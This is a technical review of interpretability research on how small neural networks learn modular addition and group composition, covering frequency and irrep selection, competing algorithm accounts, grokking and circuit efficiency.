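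With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. For frequency 5 on the 12-hour clock, the right answer scores 1 and the answers five hours either side of it score 0.87. Adding a wave of frequency 1 lowers those two scores by 0.87 and raises the right answer's score to 2. The best wrong answers are now two hours off and score 1, so the right answer's lead has grown from 0.13 to 1. Adding waves in this way replaces finding the common element of several cosets. The resulting template, the *approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem*, consists of picking about log n random frequencies, building neurons for each that pick out approximate cosets containing the answer, and adding up the neurons' outputs.

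McCracken and colleagues compare the template to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of connections level by level. Programmers can write breadth-first search with different data structures and still call it the same algorithm. McCracken and colleagues think Clock and Pizza differ only in that way.

### Why about log n frequencies are enough

To estimate how many frequencies a network needs, McCracken and colleagues model the score of an answer that is r away from the right one as

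h(r) = cos(2πf₁r/n) + … + cos(2πf_m r/n),

with m frequencies drawn at random. The right answer scores m. With probability at least ρ, every wrong answer trails by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

A wrong answer can score close to m only if all m waves are near their peaks at the same r. The chance of this falls exponentially as the number of frequencies grows. With δ = π/e³, or about 0.16, the estimated chance is e⁻ᵐ for each r. Because r and −r give the same score, there are about n/2 separate cases, and the chance that at least one of them causes a failure is about (n/2)e⁻ᵐ. This falls below one half once m exceeds ln n, which is 4.1 for n = 59 and 8.3 for n = 4,013. For n = 59, the estimated failure rate is 20 percent with five frequencies and 1 percent with eight.

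The exact theorem gives a similar count, because a number n has at most log₂ n prime factors, so the problem splits into at most that many smaller ones.

The derivation is more a heuristic than a strict proof. It replaces each cosine with a parabola, which overstates the lead when a wave is far from its peak, and it assumes that all frequencies contribute equally. The frequencies a network learns aren't independent either. Across 100,000 networks trained on addition modulo 91, those that used frequency 7 were less likely to use 14 or 43. Still, the number of frequencies in trained networks grows roughly as the formula predicts. McCracken and colleagues trained transformers on moduli from 7 to 4,013 and MLPs on moduli from 3 to 4,999, and logarithmic curves fitted the counts closely. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, by Moisescu-Pareja,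 McCracken and colleagues, reports that the curves for the two kinds of attention have nearly identical constants. The evidence supports the shape of the curve better than its constants, because the training settings changed with the modulus and the count also varies with network width.

### When networks use every frequency

MLPs with one hidden layer and *one-hot* inputs, where each number has its own input line wired directly to the hidden neurons, use far more than log n frequencies. They learn all ⌊n/2⌋ available frequencies, or 29 for n = 59. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding table reduces this to a handful. They tested moduli from 59 to 66 with 1,024 neurons per layer and kept the weight decay, learning rate and share of training data the same throughout, so the architecture is probably the cause.

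Others have since found the same full coverage in networks with one hidden layer. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that 512 neurons each learned one frequency and together covered all 11. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that neurons spread almost evenly over the available frequencies.

Using every frequency gives the largest possible lead. For n = 59 and equal weights, the right answer scores 29 and each of the 58 wrong answers scores exactly −0.5. A handful of frequencies gives a smaller lead, which is evidently enough. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why depth or an embedding table causes the change. They suggest that the training dynamics may differ greatly, or that the networks learn something that this study and earlier ones missed.

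The template calls for about log n frequencies, so a strict reading excludes the one-hot networks, even though their neurons are also waves. For a map of algorithms, this boundary may matter more than the one between Clock and Pizza.

### How well the template fits deeper networks

The template also describes individual neurons. McCracken and colleagues tested this description in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers by replacing neurons with fitted waves and checking whether the network still got every answer right. They trained ten networks for each combination of learning rate and weight decay, and a combination passed only if all ten kept perfect accuracy. Much of the grid of combinations passed.

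A wave in a plus a wave in b was enough to describe the neurons in every layer of the MLPs, but only in the first layer of the transformers. Later transformer layers also needed waves in a+b, the quantity that a Clock computes, and some neurons mixed both forms. In one-layer networks, a single wave fit the neurons better as their number grew from 512 to about 16,000, while narrower networks had traces of a second frequency.

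A few neurons don't fit the model. About a quarter of the MLPs trained on addition modulo 91 contained neurons that combine several related frequencies, such as 7, 14 and 21. In the one network where McCracken and colleagues tried deleting all the neurons in such a group, the accuracy hardly changed.

They also propose that the looping embeddings Zhong and colleagues could not classify come from how the plots pair principal components. Plotting two components with the same frequency against each other gives a circle, while plotting two with different frequencies gives a looping curve. This cannot fully explain the networks missing from the 2023 diagram, because the circularity test evaluated each component separately and a component with a single clean wave would have passed.

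### One algorithm or two

Part of the disagreement is about the word "algorithm". Zhong and colleagues use it for what a network does with one circle, so a single network can contain several algorithms. McCracken and colleagues use it for the strategy of the whole network. In that sense, the boundary Zhong and colleagues drew in 2023 separates two ways of carrying out one strategy, and the regularities that might amount to a law are at the level of the whole network, in how many frequencies it uses and how that number depends on architecture. The shared first-layer geometry supports this view and would also explain why the 2023 diagnostics overlap so much between the two kinds of attention.

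The template may be too loose to explain much. By definition, an approximate coset can be any run of steps, up to the entire set of numbers. At frequency 1 the step is 1, so any stretch of consecutive numbers qualifies. McCracken and colleagues note that every sinusoidal function satisfies their theorem that neurons respond on approximate cosets, so for a neuron already known to compute such a function, the theorem adds a description but no further prediction.

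The results for composite moduli raise the same worry, because the template fits two different outcomes and predicted neither. On addition modulo 66, networks favoured frequencies that give exact cosets, and McCracken and colleagues take this as strong evidence for the template. Modulo 91, MLPs showed no such preference, which led the researchers to the idea of approximate cosets.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues face a version of this problem when they extend their claim to the networks with a torus. They point out that the disc is a projection of the torus and suggest that all these networks factor one map from a torus to a circle. But two circular embeddings already form a torus, and their map, with its products of sines and cosines, is modular addition expressed in angles. Any network that starts from circular embeddings and gets every answer right, including a Clock, factors this map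 in some way.

McCracken and colleagues place their template at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which concerns the problem a system solves. Marr's algorithmic level concerns how the system solves it. Clock and Pizza could therefore be the same at the computational level and still be different algorithms. McCracken and colleagues use Marr's levels only in hindsight, so this doesn't refute them, but it weakens the inference that networks sharing a template also share an algorithm.

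The template rules out stored tables and neurons without periodic responses. It captures what these networks have in common, but those shared features are not enough to determine whether attention changes how they combine their inputs.

### Experiments that would separate the two readings

Rotating the hidden signal would test for a difference directly. Suppose we keep a single frequency and rotate the two-dimensional signal entering the MLP by an angle ψ. In a Pizza, this signal is the midpoint, at angle w(a+b)/2, and the MLP doubles the angle, so the answer should rotate by 2ψ. In a Clock, the attention layer has already produced the angle w(a+b), so the answer should rotate by ψ. A half turn should therefore leave a Pizza's answer unchanged and move a Clock's to the opposite side of the circle.

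Repeating this at many attention rates would show whether the 2023 boundary separates two mechanisms. If the answer moves by about 2ψ on both sides of the boundary, the networks share one mechanism and the boundary marks a change of degree. If the shift changes from 2ψ to ψ across the boundary, the networks combine their inputs in two different ways. Networks near the boundary might do both, with a weaker response at each of the two positions.

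Changing the amplitude of the signal would be another test. *Attacking the Representation Manifold* splits small, deliberately harmful changes to the embeddings into those that change the angle and those that change the amplitude. In a Pizza, reducing the amplitude should do the most harm when a and b are nearly opposite, because their midpoint is already close to the centre, whereas in a Clock the harm should not depend on a−b.

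Experiments on the existing models could also settle a conflict in the published results. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues infer from the activity of Clock neurons that the network's scores must depend on a−b, but Zhong and colleagues found no clear dependence on a−b in Model B's scores for the right answer. Neurons at double the frequency might cancel it, as they largely do in the network of Yip and colleagues. Removing those neurons from Model B and measuring its scores again would show whether the rest of the network runs the Pizza algorithm.

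The best test of the template itself is to predict, before training, either the number of frequencies for an architecture that nobody has tried or a modulus for which networks will tend to learn exact cosets.

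## Which representations networks learn for finite groups

Predicting which frequencies a network will learn for modular addition is a special case of predicting which representations it will learn for a finite group. Each finite group has a rule for combining two elements into a third, and modular addition is one such rule. Each group also has its own irreducible representations, which play the part of frequencies, and a network can learn the group's rule using only some of them.

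### Groups and irreducible representations

A *group* is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into another element of the set. The rule must satisfy (ab)c = a(bc). The set must contain an identity, which leaves every element unchanged when combined with it, and every element must have an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The numbers 0 to 58 form a group under addition modulo 59.

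The six permutations of three objects form another group. They are the identity, three swaps of two objects, and two cycles that move every object one place round. The product ab means doing b first and then a. If a swaps the objects in positions 1 and 2, and b swaps those in positions 2 and 3, then ab moves the object in position 1 to position 2, the one in 2 to 3 and the one in 3 to 1. Doing the swaps in the other order gives the opposite cycle. Groups in which the order never matters, such as modular addition, are called *abelian*.

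A *representation* assigns a square matrix ρ(g) to every element g so that ρ(ab) = ρ(a)ρ(b). Multiplying the matrices then reproduces the group's rule. An *irreducible representation*, or irrep, is one that does not split into smaller ones. The permutations of three objects have three irreps:

- The trivial irrep assigns the number 1 to everything.
- The sign irrep assigns 1 to the identity and the two cycles and −1 to the three swaps.
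- The two-dimensional irrep comes from placing the objects at the corners of an equilateral triangle. A cycle then rotates the triangle by 120 or 240 degrees, a swap reflects it, and the irrep consists of the 2 × 2 matrices of these movements.

The squares of the dimensions always add up to the number of elements, here 1 + 1 + 4 = 6.

For addition modulo 59 and a frequency k, with w = 2πk/59 as before, assign to the number t the matrix

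ρ(t) = [cos wt, −sin wt; sin wt, cos wt],

which rotates the plane by the angle wt. Rotating by wb and then by wa is the same as rotating by w(a+b), so this is a representation, and it is irreducible. Each of the 29 frequencies is therefore an irrep, and the entries of its matrices are the coordinates of the numbers on the circle. If complex numbers are allowed, each rotation splits into two one-dimensional irreps, with frequencies k and 59 − k. A network with real weights always uses the two together.

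### Composition via representations

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, used irreps to extend the angle-adding algorithm from modular addition to every finite group. Their algorithm looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and gives each candidate answer c the score

score(c) = tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)) = tr ρ(abc⁻¹),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest for the identity matrix, so the right answer, for which abc⁻¹ is the identity, gets the top score. For modular addition the score is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the Clock's.

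In the two-dimensional irrep of the three-object group, the trace is 2 for the identity, −1 for a cycle and 0 for a swap. For the two swaps a and b above, the right answer scores 2, the identity and the other cycle score −1, and the three swaps score 0. The sign irrep gives 1 to the right answer, the identity and the other cycle, so on its own it leaves a three-way tie. Adding its scores to those of the two-dimensional irrep still increases the right answer's lead from 2 to 3.

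A network therefore needs only one *faithful* irrep, meaning one that assigns a different matrix to every element. The 120 permutations of five objects have seven irreps, with dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, and all except the two one-dimensional ones are faithful. Of the sets that leave out the trivial irrep, 62 are enough to solve the task. For addition modulo 59, any non-empty set of frequencies is enough in principle, which gives more than 500 million sets. Networks that use different sets still run the same algorithm in the sense of Chughtai and colleagues.

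Chughtai and colleagues distinguish *strong universality*, the claim that all networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits, from *weak universality*, the claim that such networks follow the same principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways.

### Fifty networks on the permutations of five objects

Their main experiment trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons to combine permutations of five objects. It learned two irreps, the sign and the four-dimensional "standard" irrep, the counterpart of the triangle for five objects. The standard irrep accounted for 93 percent of the variance of the input embeddings and the sign for the other 7 percent. The standard irrep used 119 neurons, the sign used 7, and the other 2 never fired. The sign appeared in the scores around epoch 250 and the standard irrep around epoch 50,000.

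The strongest evidence comes from deleting parts of the network's activity. The intact network had a loss of 0.0000024. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matches ρ(ab) in the standard irrep raised the loss to 7.55, above the 4.79 of a uniform guess among 120 answers. Removing the parts that depend on a alone or b alone did not change the loss, although they make up most of the activity. Only 11 percent of the variance in the neurons for the standard irrep matched ρ(ab).

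The irreps that the networks learned varied across 50 seeds, even with the same architecture and training data. Most networks learned two irreps, and the sign and standard irreps were the most common. The other four-dimensional irrep, the standard one multiplied by the sign, appeared about as often as each of the five-dimensional ones. No network learned the six-dimensional irrep.

Chughtai and colleagues also trained multilayer perceptrons and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds each. The groups were addition modulo 113 and 118, the rotations and reflections of polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the permutations of five and of six objects, and the even permutations of five objects. In every case the learned irreps explained at least 93 percent of the variance of the embeddings and output weights. The transformers consistently learned fewer irreps than the perceptrons, despite having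 more parameters. The algorithm fit less well in one case, transformers trained on addition modulo 118. Keeping only the components that the algorithm predicts raised their average loss from less than one millionth to 0.26. This is still far below the loss from random guessing, but it suggests that those transformers also used something besides the algorithm.

### A rival account based on cosets

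Stander and colleagues proposed a different mechanism for permutation groups, based on cosets, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). Combining one fixed element with every member of a *subgroup*, a subset that is itself a group, produces a coset. In modular addition, cosets are evenly spaced sets of numbers. Among the permutations of three objects, the two that leave the object in position 1 in place form a subgroup. Its other cosets are the pair that moves this object to position 2 and the pair that moves it to position 3.

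A network can detect cosets by subtracting numbers and replacing negative results with zero, without multiplying any matrices. Suppose the three positions have the values −1, 0 and 1. To check whether ab moves the object in position 1 to position 2, one neuron can take the value of the position to which b moves that object and subtract the value of the position from which a moves an object to position 2. The difference is zero exactly when ab makes this move. A pair of ReLU neurons computes the absolute value of the difference, and the output weights subtract it from the score of every permutation that makes the move. With one such pair for each of the nine combinations of start and end positions, the right answer scores 0 and every wrong answer scores −2 or less.

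This hand-built circuit would pass most of the tests in the 2023 experiments. Because −1, 0 and 1 sum to zero, the weights for a and for b are combinations of entries of the two-dimensional irrep. With five objects, the same construction uses only the standard irrep, while the cosets of the even permutations correspond to the sign irrep. The main network learned these two irreps. The neurons' activity would also contain a part that matches ρ(ab), because their average activity over all pairs with the same product depends on that product.

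The number of different values among a neuron's input weights is a more informative measurement. A neuron that depends only on where a permutation sends one object needs at most five different weights for the 120 permutations of five objects, while a neuron that uses an arbitrary combination of the standard irrep's entries can have 120.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) looked for one description that covers both accounts. They tested it by deriving guarantees about trained networks from it, much as Yip and colleagues had done for modular addition.

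### Three proofs and what they assume

Three 2026 papers prove results about how training arrives at particular irreps. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues derive the order in which irreps appear. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* covers arbitrary finite groups, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* covers how frequencies compete inside a neuron.

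| Work | Activation | Starting weights | Input encoding | What the proof determines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marchetti and colleagues | Polynomial (quadratic for two inputs) | Vanishingly small | Rearrangements of one fixed list of numbers | Order in which irreps appear |
| *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* | Quadratic | Random directions of fixed length, with a small output scale | One-hot | Each neuron ends with one irrep |
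| *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* | Quadratic | Very small, all frequencies equally strong | One-hot | Which frequency wins in a given neuron |

All three proofs assume a network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding table, trained on every possible input. They therefore don't cover memorization, which can only be detected by testing the network on examples it has not seen.

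### One irrep per neuron

For a finite group, a neuron with quadratic activation computes (θ¹(a) + θ²(b))², multiplies the result by an output weight ξ(c) and adds it to the score of c. The June 2026 proof in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* shows that with probability one the neuron's weights settle on a single non-trivial irrep and its complex conjugate. For an irrep with real entries, the result amounts to

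θ¹(a) = uᵀρ(a)w, θ²(b) = wᵀρ(b)v, ξ(c) = uᵀρ(c)v,

up to scale, where u, v and w are vectors. Each neuron thus uses only a thin slice of the matrices, and the same w appears in both input weights.

The proof treats training as increasing a quantity called the energy, which measures how well the three sets of weights match. Because the network's outputs are still small, each neuron's energy increases independently of the others. The proof then classifies all the points where the energy could stop increasing. Some can be reached only from a set of starting points with probability zero, and at others the slightest disturbance lets the energy increase again. Only the single-irrep solutions remain.

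This form helps explain why the matrix account and the coset account are hard to tell apart. The square contains the product 2 · uᵀρ(a)w · wᵀρ(b)v. If the vectors w of different neurons point evenly in all directions, these products add up to a multiple of uᵀρ(ab)v, so together the neurons perform matrix multiplication. If u and v each single out one object's position, the same kind of neuron detects a coset. The theorem doesn't determine how the vectors are distributed for a non-abelian group, so it doesn't show which description fits better.

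It also leaves open which irrep a neuron ends up with. In experiments on the permutations of four objects, the larger the irrep, the more neurons learned it, even though the highest possible energy falls with the irrep's dimension d, in proportion to 1/√d for irreps with real entries. The paper attributes this to the starting weights, which have a larger share in larger irreps, enough to outweigh the lower maximum energy. The irreps of this group have dimensions 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, and a random list of 24 weights has on average d²/24 of its squared length in an irrep of dimension d. That is 37.5 percent for each three-dimensional irrep but about 4 percent for the sign.

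### Order from the input encoding

Marchetti and colleagues study a longer task, in which a network receives k group elements and must output their product. They encode each element by rearranging a fixed list of numbers x, which has one entry per group element. If x is a single 1 among zeros, this is the one-hot encoding. The *Fourier content* of x, written x̂[ρ], is the amount of each irrep ρ in x.

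With vanishingly small starting weights, most neurons hardly affect the output for a long time. They turn slowly towards whichever direction best matches the error that remains. Then some of them grow abruptly, the loss drops, and the irrep they carry disappears from the error. The others continue with what is left, so the loss falls in steps. Marchetti and colleagues prove that the next irrep to appear is the one with the largest value of

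‖x̂[ρ]‖ᵏ⁺¹ / (Cn)^((k−1)/2),

where n is the irrep's dimension, C is 1 for a real irrep and 2 otherwise, and ‖x̂[ρ]‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix x̂[ρ] stretches a vector. For the later part of each step, in which the newly grown neurons fit the target together, they assume rather than prove that these neurons keep to their irrep. In experiments with two inputs, networks learned irreps one at a time in the predicted order.

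The encoding can therefore determine which irrep the network learns first. For two inputs and permutations of three objects, equal Fourier content gives the sign irrep a value of 1 and the two-dimensional irrep 0.71, so the network learns the sign first. Reducing the sign's content in x by more than 11 percent reverses the order. Longer sequences favour low-dimensional irreps more strongly. For one-hot inputs and permutations of five objects, the sign's value is twice that of a four-dimensional irrep with two inputs and 512 times as large with ten.

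The theorem requires all the values to be different, and one-hot inputs often violate this condition. In addition modulo 59, all 29 frequencies tie. For permutations of five objects, the standard irrep ties with its sign-multiplied counterpart, but Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the standard one more often. Marchetti and colleagues say their result establishes a form of strong universality, with small irreps learned first, that is hard to see with only two inputs. Their claim holds for the order of learning, but this doesn't guarantee that every network learns the same set of irreps.

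In their setting, a network that is wide enough eventually learns every irrep in the encoding. Their construction needs up to 7,140 neurons to compose two permutations of five objects, compared with the 128 in the 2023 network. They found partial solutions in networks below the necessary width, so width probably determines how many of the irreps on the list a network learns.

With one-hot inputs and k = 2, the formula for the order reduces to 1/√(Cn), which depends on dimension in the same way as the highest possible energy. The two proofs therefore rank the irreps identically, but they lead to different predictions about which irreps dominate. One concerns which neurons grow first, while the other holds the length of the weights fixed, so no neuron can outgrow the rest. Both effects could occur in one network, with most neurons on large irreps and those on small irreps growing earliest.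 The main 2023 network is consistent with this, since it learned the sign irrep first but used only 7 neurons for it. The absence of the six-dimensional irrep is not. Random initialization gives that irrep 30 percent of the squared weight, more than any other, yet none of the 50 networks learned it. Those networks had ReLUs, embedding tables and weight decay, any of which could be the reason.

### The lottery inside a neuron

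For modular addition, all frequencies have the same dimension, so dimension cannot determine which ones a network learns. Chughtai and colleagues suggested in 2023 that random starting weights might already contain "lottery tickets" that could be used to predict the learned features. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (February 2026) explains how this happens.

Any list of starting weights is a sum of waves, one for each frequency. In a neuron, each frequency has an input strength α, an output strength β and a misalignment D = 2φ − ψ, where φ is the angle of the input wave and ψ that of the output wave. A trained neuron has D = 0, the doubling of the angle that Yip and colleagues observed. While the network's outputs are small, each frequency approximately follows

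dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D

dD/dt = −p(4β − α²/β) sin D,

where p is the modulus. No equation contains another frequency, so the frequencies grow side by side without interfering. A frequency grows fastest when it is aligned, and one whose misalignment exceeds 90 degrees shrinks at first.

Small advantages become large because a frequency grows faster as it gets stronger. For an aligned frequency with α² = 2β², the equations give β(t) = β₀/(1 − 2pβ₀t), which becomes infinite at a finite time. If one frequency starts 10 percent stronger than another, the weaker one has grown only elevenfold when the formula for the stronger one diverges. In a real network the approximation fails before that point, but by then one frequency dominates the neuron.

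The proof assumes that all frequencies start equally strong, in which case the one with the smallest initial misalignment dominates with high probability. In experiments with a modulus of 23 and 512 neurons, the dominant frequency typically had both a comparatively large initial strength and a small misalignment. The proof uses a quadratic activation, which is an imperfect substitute for ReLU. Training with the quadratic activation is often unstable because a few well-aligned neurons outgrow the rest, while ReLU neurons also have weak components at multiples of their main frequency.

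A neuron's frequency can therefore often be predicted before training from the starting weights, but the training conditions alone give only probabilities. The June proof shows that, for abelian groups with an odd number of elements, random starting directions make every non-trivial irrep equally likely. With a modulus of 23, each neuron then has a 1 in 11 chance of learning any given one of the 11 frequencies.

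The effect of this on the whole network depends on its width. If 512 neurons draw their frequencies independently, the chance that any of the 11 is missing is below 1 in 10²⁰, so practically every seed gives the same set of frequencies. With 20 neurons, between one and two would be missing on average, and which ones would depend on the seed. This calculation doesn't apply to the handful of frequencies in networks with an embedding table, because all the neurons read from the same table and so their draws are not independent.

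### Maximum margin

Another approach is to work out which solution is best, ignoring the path of training. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) did this for modular addition and other algebraic tasks in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. They looked for the weights of limited size that give the largest average margin, which is the right answer's score minus the mean score of all answers, summed over all input pairs. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* points out that their measure of weight size is non-standard and differs from the one used in ordinary weight decay. It also shows that while outputs are small, lowering the usual loss is nearly equivalent to raising this margin. The two approaches therefore agree about early training, but the equivalence no longer holds once the outputs have grown.

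The same paper also tested how much a network gains from the larger lead that comes with more frequencies. It built predictors for addition modulo 23 from 128 ideal neurons of fixed scale and varied the number of frequencies. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four and practically zero with all 11. If training always found the best solution for a given size of weights, the set of frequencies would not depend on the seed.

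For the permutations of five objects, Chughtai and colleagues report that the standard irrep multiplied by the sign performs better than the standard irrep at the same total weight, but that their networks learned the standard irrep more often.

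## How the amount of training data decides between memorizing and generalizing

A network trained on only part of an addition table can fit that part with two kinds of algorithm. A *memorizing algorithm* stores an answer for each training example and gives arbitrary answers to all other inputs. A *generalizing algorithm*, such as the Clock or the Pizza, computes the rule. Test accuracy can distinguish them because they give the same answers on the training set but different answers on unseen inputs.

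Accuracy on unseen sums is only a rough test of whether a network has memorized or generalized. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, note that a network can memorize in at least two ways, one of which gives a + b and b + a the same answer. After training on a random 30 percent of the sums, such a network would also get about 30 percent of the unseen sums right without having learned to add. Researchers know little about how memorizing networks work inside, and Varma and colleagues count as memorization whatever the trigonometric formula leaves unexplained. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, networks memorize through a disturbed version of the same competition between frequencies that later yields the rule, so a memorizing network may be more than a lookup table.

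### Grokking and the share of the table

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave delayed generalization its name. They trained two-layer transformers on parts of the tables of a dozen operations, including modular arithmetic and the composition of permutations. In their best-known run, a network learned division modulo 97 from half the table. It fitted the training examples within 1,000 steps, barely generalized before step 100,000, and reached near-perfect test accuracy after nearly a million steps. They used no weight decay in this run, to show how late generalization can begin.

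The delay between fitting the training examples and generalizing depends strongly on the amount of data. For permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30 percent of the table as training data, each percentage point removed lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 percent, which compounds to a fivefold to eightfold increase over five points. The time needed to fit the training examples stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps throughout. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose together. In *Exploring Grokking* (2024), a network trained on 30 percent of a table modulo 97 fitted its training examples after about 200 steps and generalized fully after 9,100.

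How much data a network needs to generalize also depends on the task. Operations where the order of the inputs doesn't matter tended to need less of the table. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, Power and colleagues saw no generalization within 100,000 steps, even when the network trained on 95 percent of the table.

Delayed generalization does not prove that a network has switched algorithms. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, which fits a single weighted sum throughout training. The claim that training data determine which algorithm a network learns requires an explanation of why the network would switch.

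### Why storing examples becomes expensive

Varma and colleagues base their account on the *efficiency* of a circuit, meaning how large its scores are for a given weight norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). Once a network gets every training example right, it can still lower its loss by making all its scores larger. This takes larger weights, but weight decay pushes the weights down. So when two circuits both fit the data, training with weight decay shifts weight towards the more efficient one.

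A generalizing circuit already gives the right answer to a new training example, so its weights don't need to grow. A memorizing circuit has to change for nearly every new example, which increases its weight norm. With only a handful of examples, memorizing probably requires a smaller norm than generalizing. Varma and colleagues call the dataset size at which the two norms are equal the *critical dataset size*.

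As an example with invented numbers, suppose the generalizing circuit needs a norm of 30 to produce scores of a certain size, and each memorized example adds 1 to the squared norm of the memorizing circuit. Memorizing N examples then takes a norm of √N, which equals 30 at N = 900 and exceeds it for larger N.

Varma and colleagues also derive how a simplified network would divide its output between the two circuits. In their model, multiplying a circuit's weights by c multiplies its scores by c^κ. If κ is 2 or more, the cheaper circuit takes everything. If κ is below 2, both survive, with strengths proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)), where P is the norm that each needs for scores of the same size. With κ = 1.2, the value in their simulations, the exponent is −3, and the invented costs give these shares:

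| Training examples | Norm to memorize | Norm to generalize | Generalizing circuit's share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 30 | 23% |
| 900 | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 40 | 30 | 70% |
| 3,600 | 60 | 30 | 89% |

In this model, the memorizing circuit confidently gives a wrong answer to every unseen input, so the network answers correctly as soon as the generalizing circuit contributes more than half of the output. Test accuracy therefore jumps at 900 examples, although the balance between the two circuits shifts gradually.

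Stronger weight decay multiplies both penalties by the same factor, so they still cross at 900. The theory therefore predicts that the critical size is the same for any nonzero weight decay.

The norms the two circuits need do not by themselves explain the delay, because the generalizing circuit must also be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues simulated two fixed circuits whose strengths gradient descent could adjust. When the generalizing circuit needed half the norm of the memorizing one but started much more slowly, it began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500 and then replaced the memorizing circuit. When both started equally fast, there was no delay. When the generalizing circuit needed twice the norm, it never grew.

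### Taking data away from a trained network

To test the theory, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible input pairs. They measured the parameter norm the networks needed to produce scores of a given size. They used random labels, which have no rule to learn, to study memorizing, and large datasets, where over 95 percent of the score pattern was trigonometric, to study generalizing. The norm rose with the number of examples in the memorizing networks and stayed flat in the generalizing ones, though both varied a lot between random seeds.

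The theory also implies that a network should lose its generalizing algorithm if training continues on too little data. Varma and colleagues took networks that had generalized from the full table and continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell almost to zero while training accuracy remained perfect. They call this *ungrokking*. The threshold size was the same for different strengths of weight decay in modular addition and in most of nine other tasks.

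Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally strong. The theory allows either a mixture of the two or one that dominates, and the experiments produced some mixtures. Of 200 networks trained from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 sums, at least six ended with intermediate test accuracy, 83 percent in one case. Others stayed at intermediate accuracy only temporarily. One network trained on 1,532 sums reached 55 percent after 8 million passes through the data, stayed there for 10 million more and then generalized completely. Varma and colleagues suspect that it had found a more efficient generalizing circuit. Partial generalization was rare enough that they needed a large sweep to find it.

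These experiments also show that the amount of data alone does not determine the outcome. Networks that had previously generalized kept about 70 percent test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 sums, while a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach the same accuracy. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds. In a set of runs on small datasets, starting from a generalizing network always led to a lower final training loss than starting from random weights, so the networks trained from scratch had not reached the lowest loss available to them.

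### Does weight decay move the threshold?

Other experiments seem to contradict the prediction that weight decay does not change the critical dataset size. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed to generalize, compared with most other changes to the training procedure. *To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) reports that weight decay moved the boundary between memorizing and generalizing towards less data.

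The most likely reason is that these experiments stopped after a fixed number of steps, 100,000 for Power and colleagues and 2,000 for Doshi and colleagues. Stronger weight decay speeds up the change from one algorithm to the other, so more networks generalize before training stops, even if the same networks would eventually generalize with weaker weight decay. Both comparisons also include runs without weight decay, to which the prediction doesn't apply. Varma and colleagues avoided much of the problem by starting from networks that had already generalized.

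The theory does not explain grokking without weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that gradient descent may have an implicit bias toward efficient solutions that acts in the same direction as weight decay. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, offer a different explanation of why grokking depends on data and weight decay, based on how training and test loss vary with the size of the weights.

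### A formula for the time to generalize

If training stops at a deadline, the time a network needs to generalize matters as much as the algorithm it would finally reach. Anish Kataria tried to put that time into a formula in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, a single-author paper from 2026. The experiment covered 384 configurations of an MLP with two hidden layers and trainable embeddings, on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. The configurations combined three widths H, four training fractions D from 0.3 to 0.97, four learning rates η and four weight decays λ from 0.1 to 3. Each ran once, for up to 150,000 steps. In 28 runs the training diverged, and 297 of the remaining 356 reached 95 percent test accuracy. For those 297, the number of steps T fits

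T ∝ H^(−0.27) · D^(−2.04) · η^(−0.50) · λ^(−0.64).

Doubling the training fraction cuts the time by a factor of about 4.1. Doubling the weight decay cuts it by a factor of 1.6, doubling the learning rate by 1.4, and doubling the width by 1.2. The exponent for the training fraction was similar for the two tasks, at −1.95 for addition and −2.12 for division, and it stayed between −2.15 and −1.88 when Kataria moved the accuracy threshold from 85 to 99 percent.

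The formula accounts for 73 percent of the variance in the logarithm of T (R² = 0.732). Letting the conditions interact raises R² to 0.821, but then the exponents are no longer constants, and the effect of data, for example, depends on the learning rate. Kataria also tested this larger model by leaving out all runs with one of the tested values, fitting the model to the rest, and predicting the omitted runs. R² was then between 0.67 and 0.76, and the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6. One prediction in ten was off by a factor of at least 2.5 to 3.4, depending on the condition.

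Results may also vary more between seeds than the paper suggests. The text gives a maximum variation of 18 percent among repeated runs, but the table includes a configuration with a mean of 350 steps and a variation of 68 percent, in which one of five runs failed to generalize.

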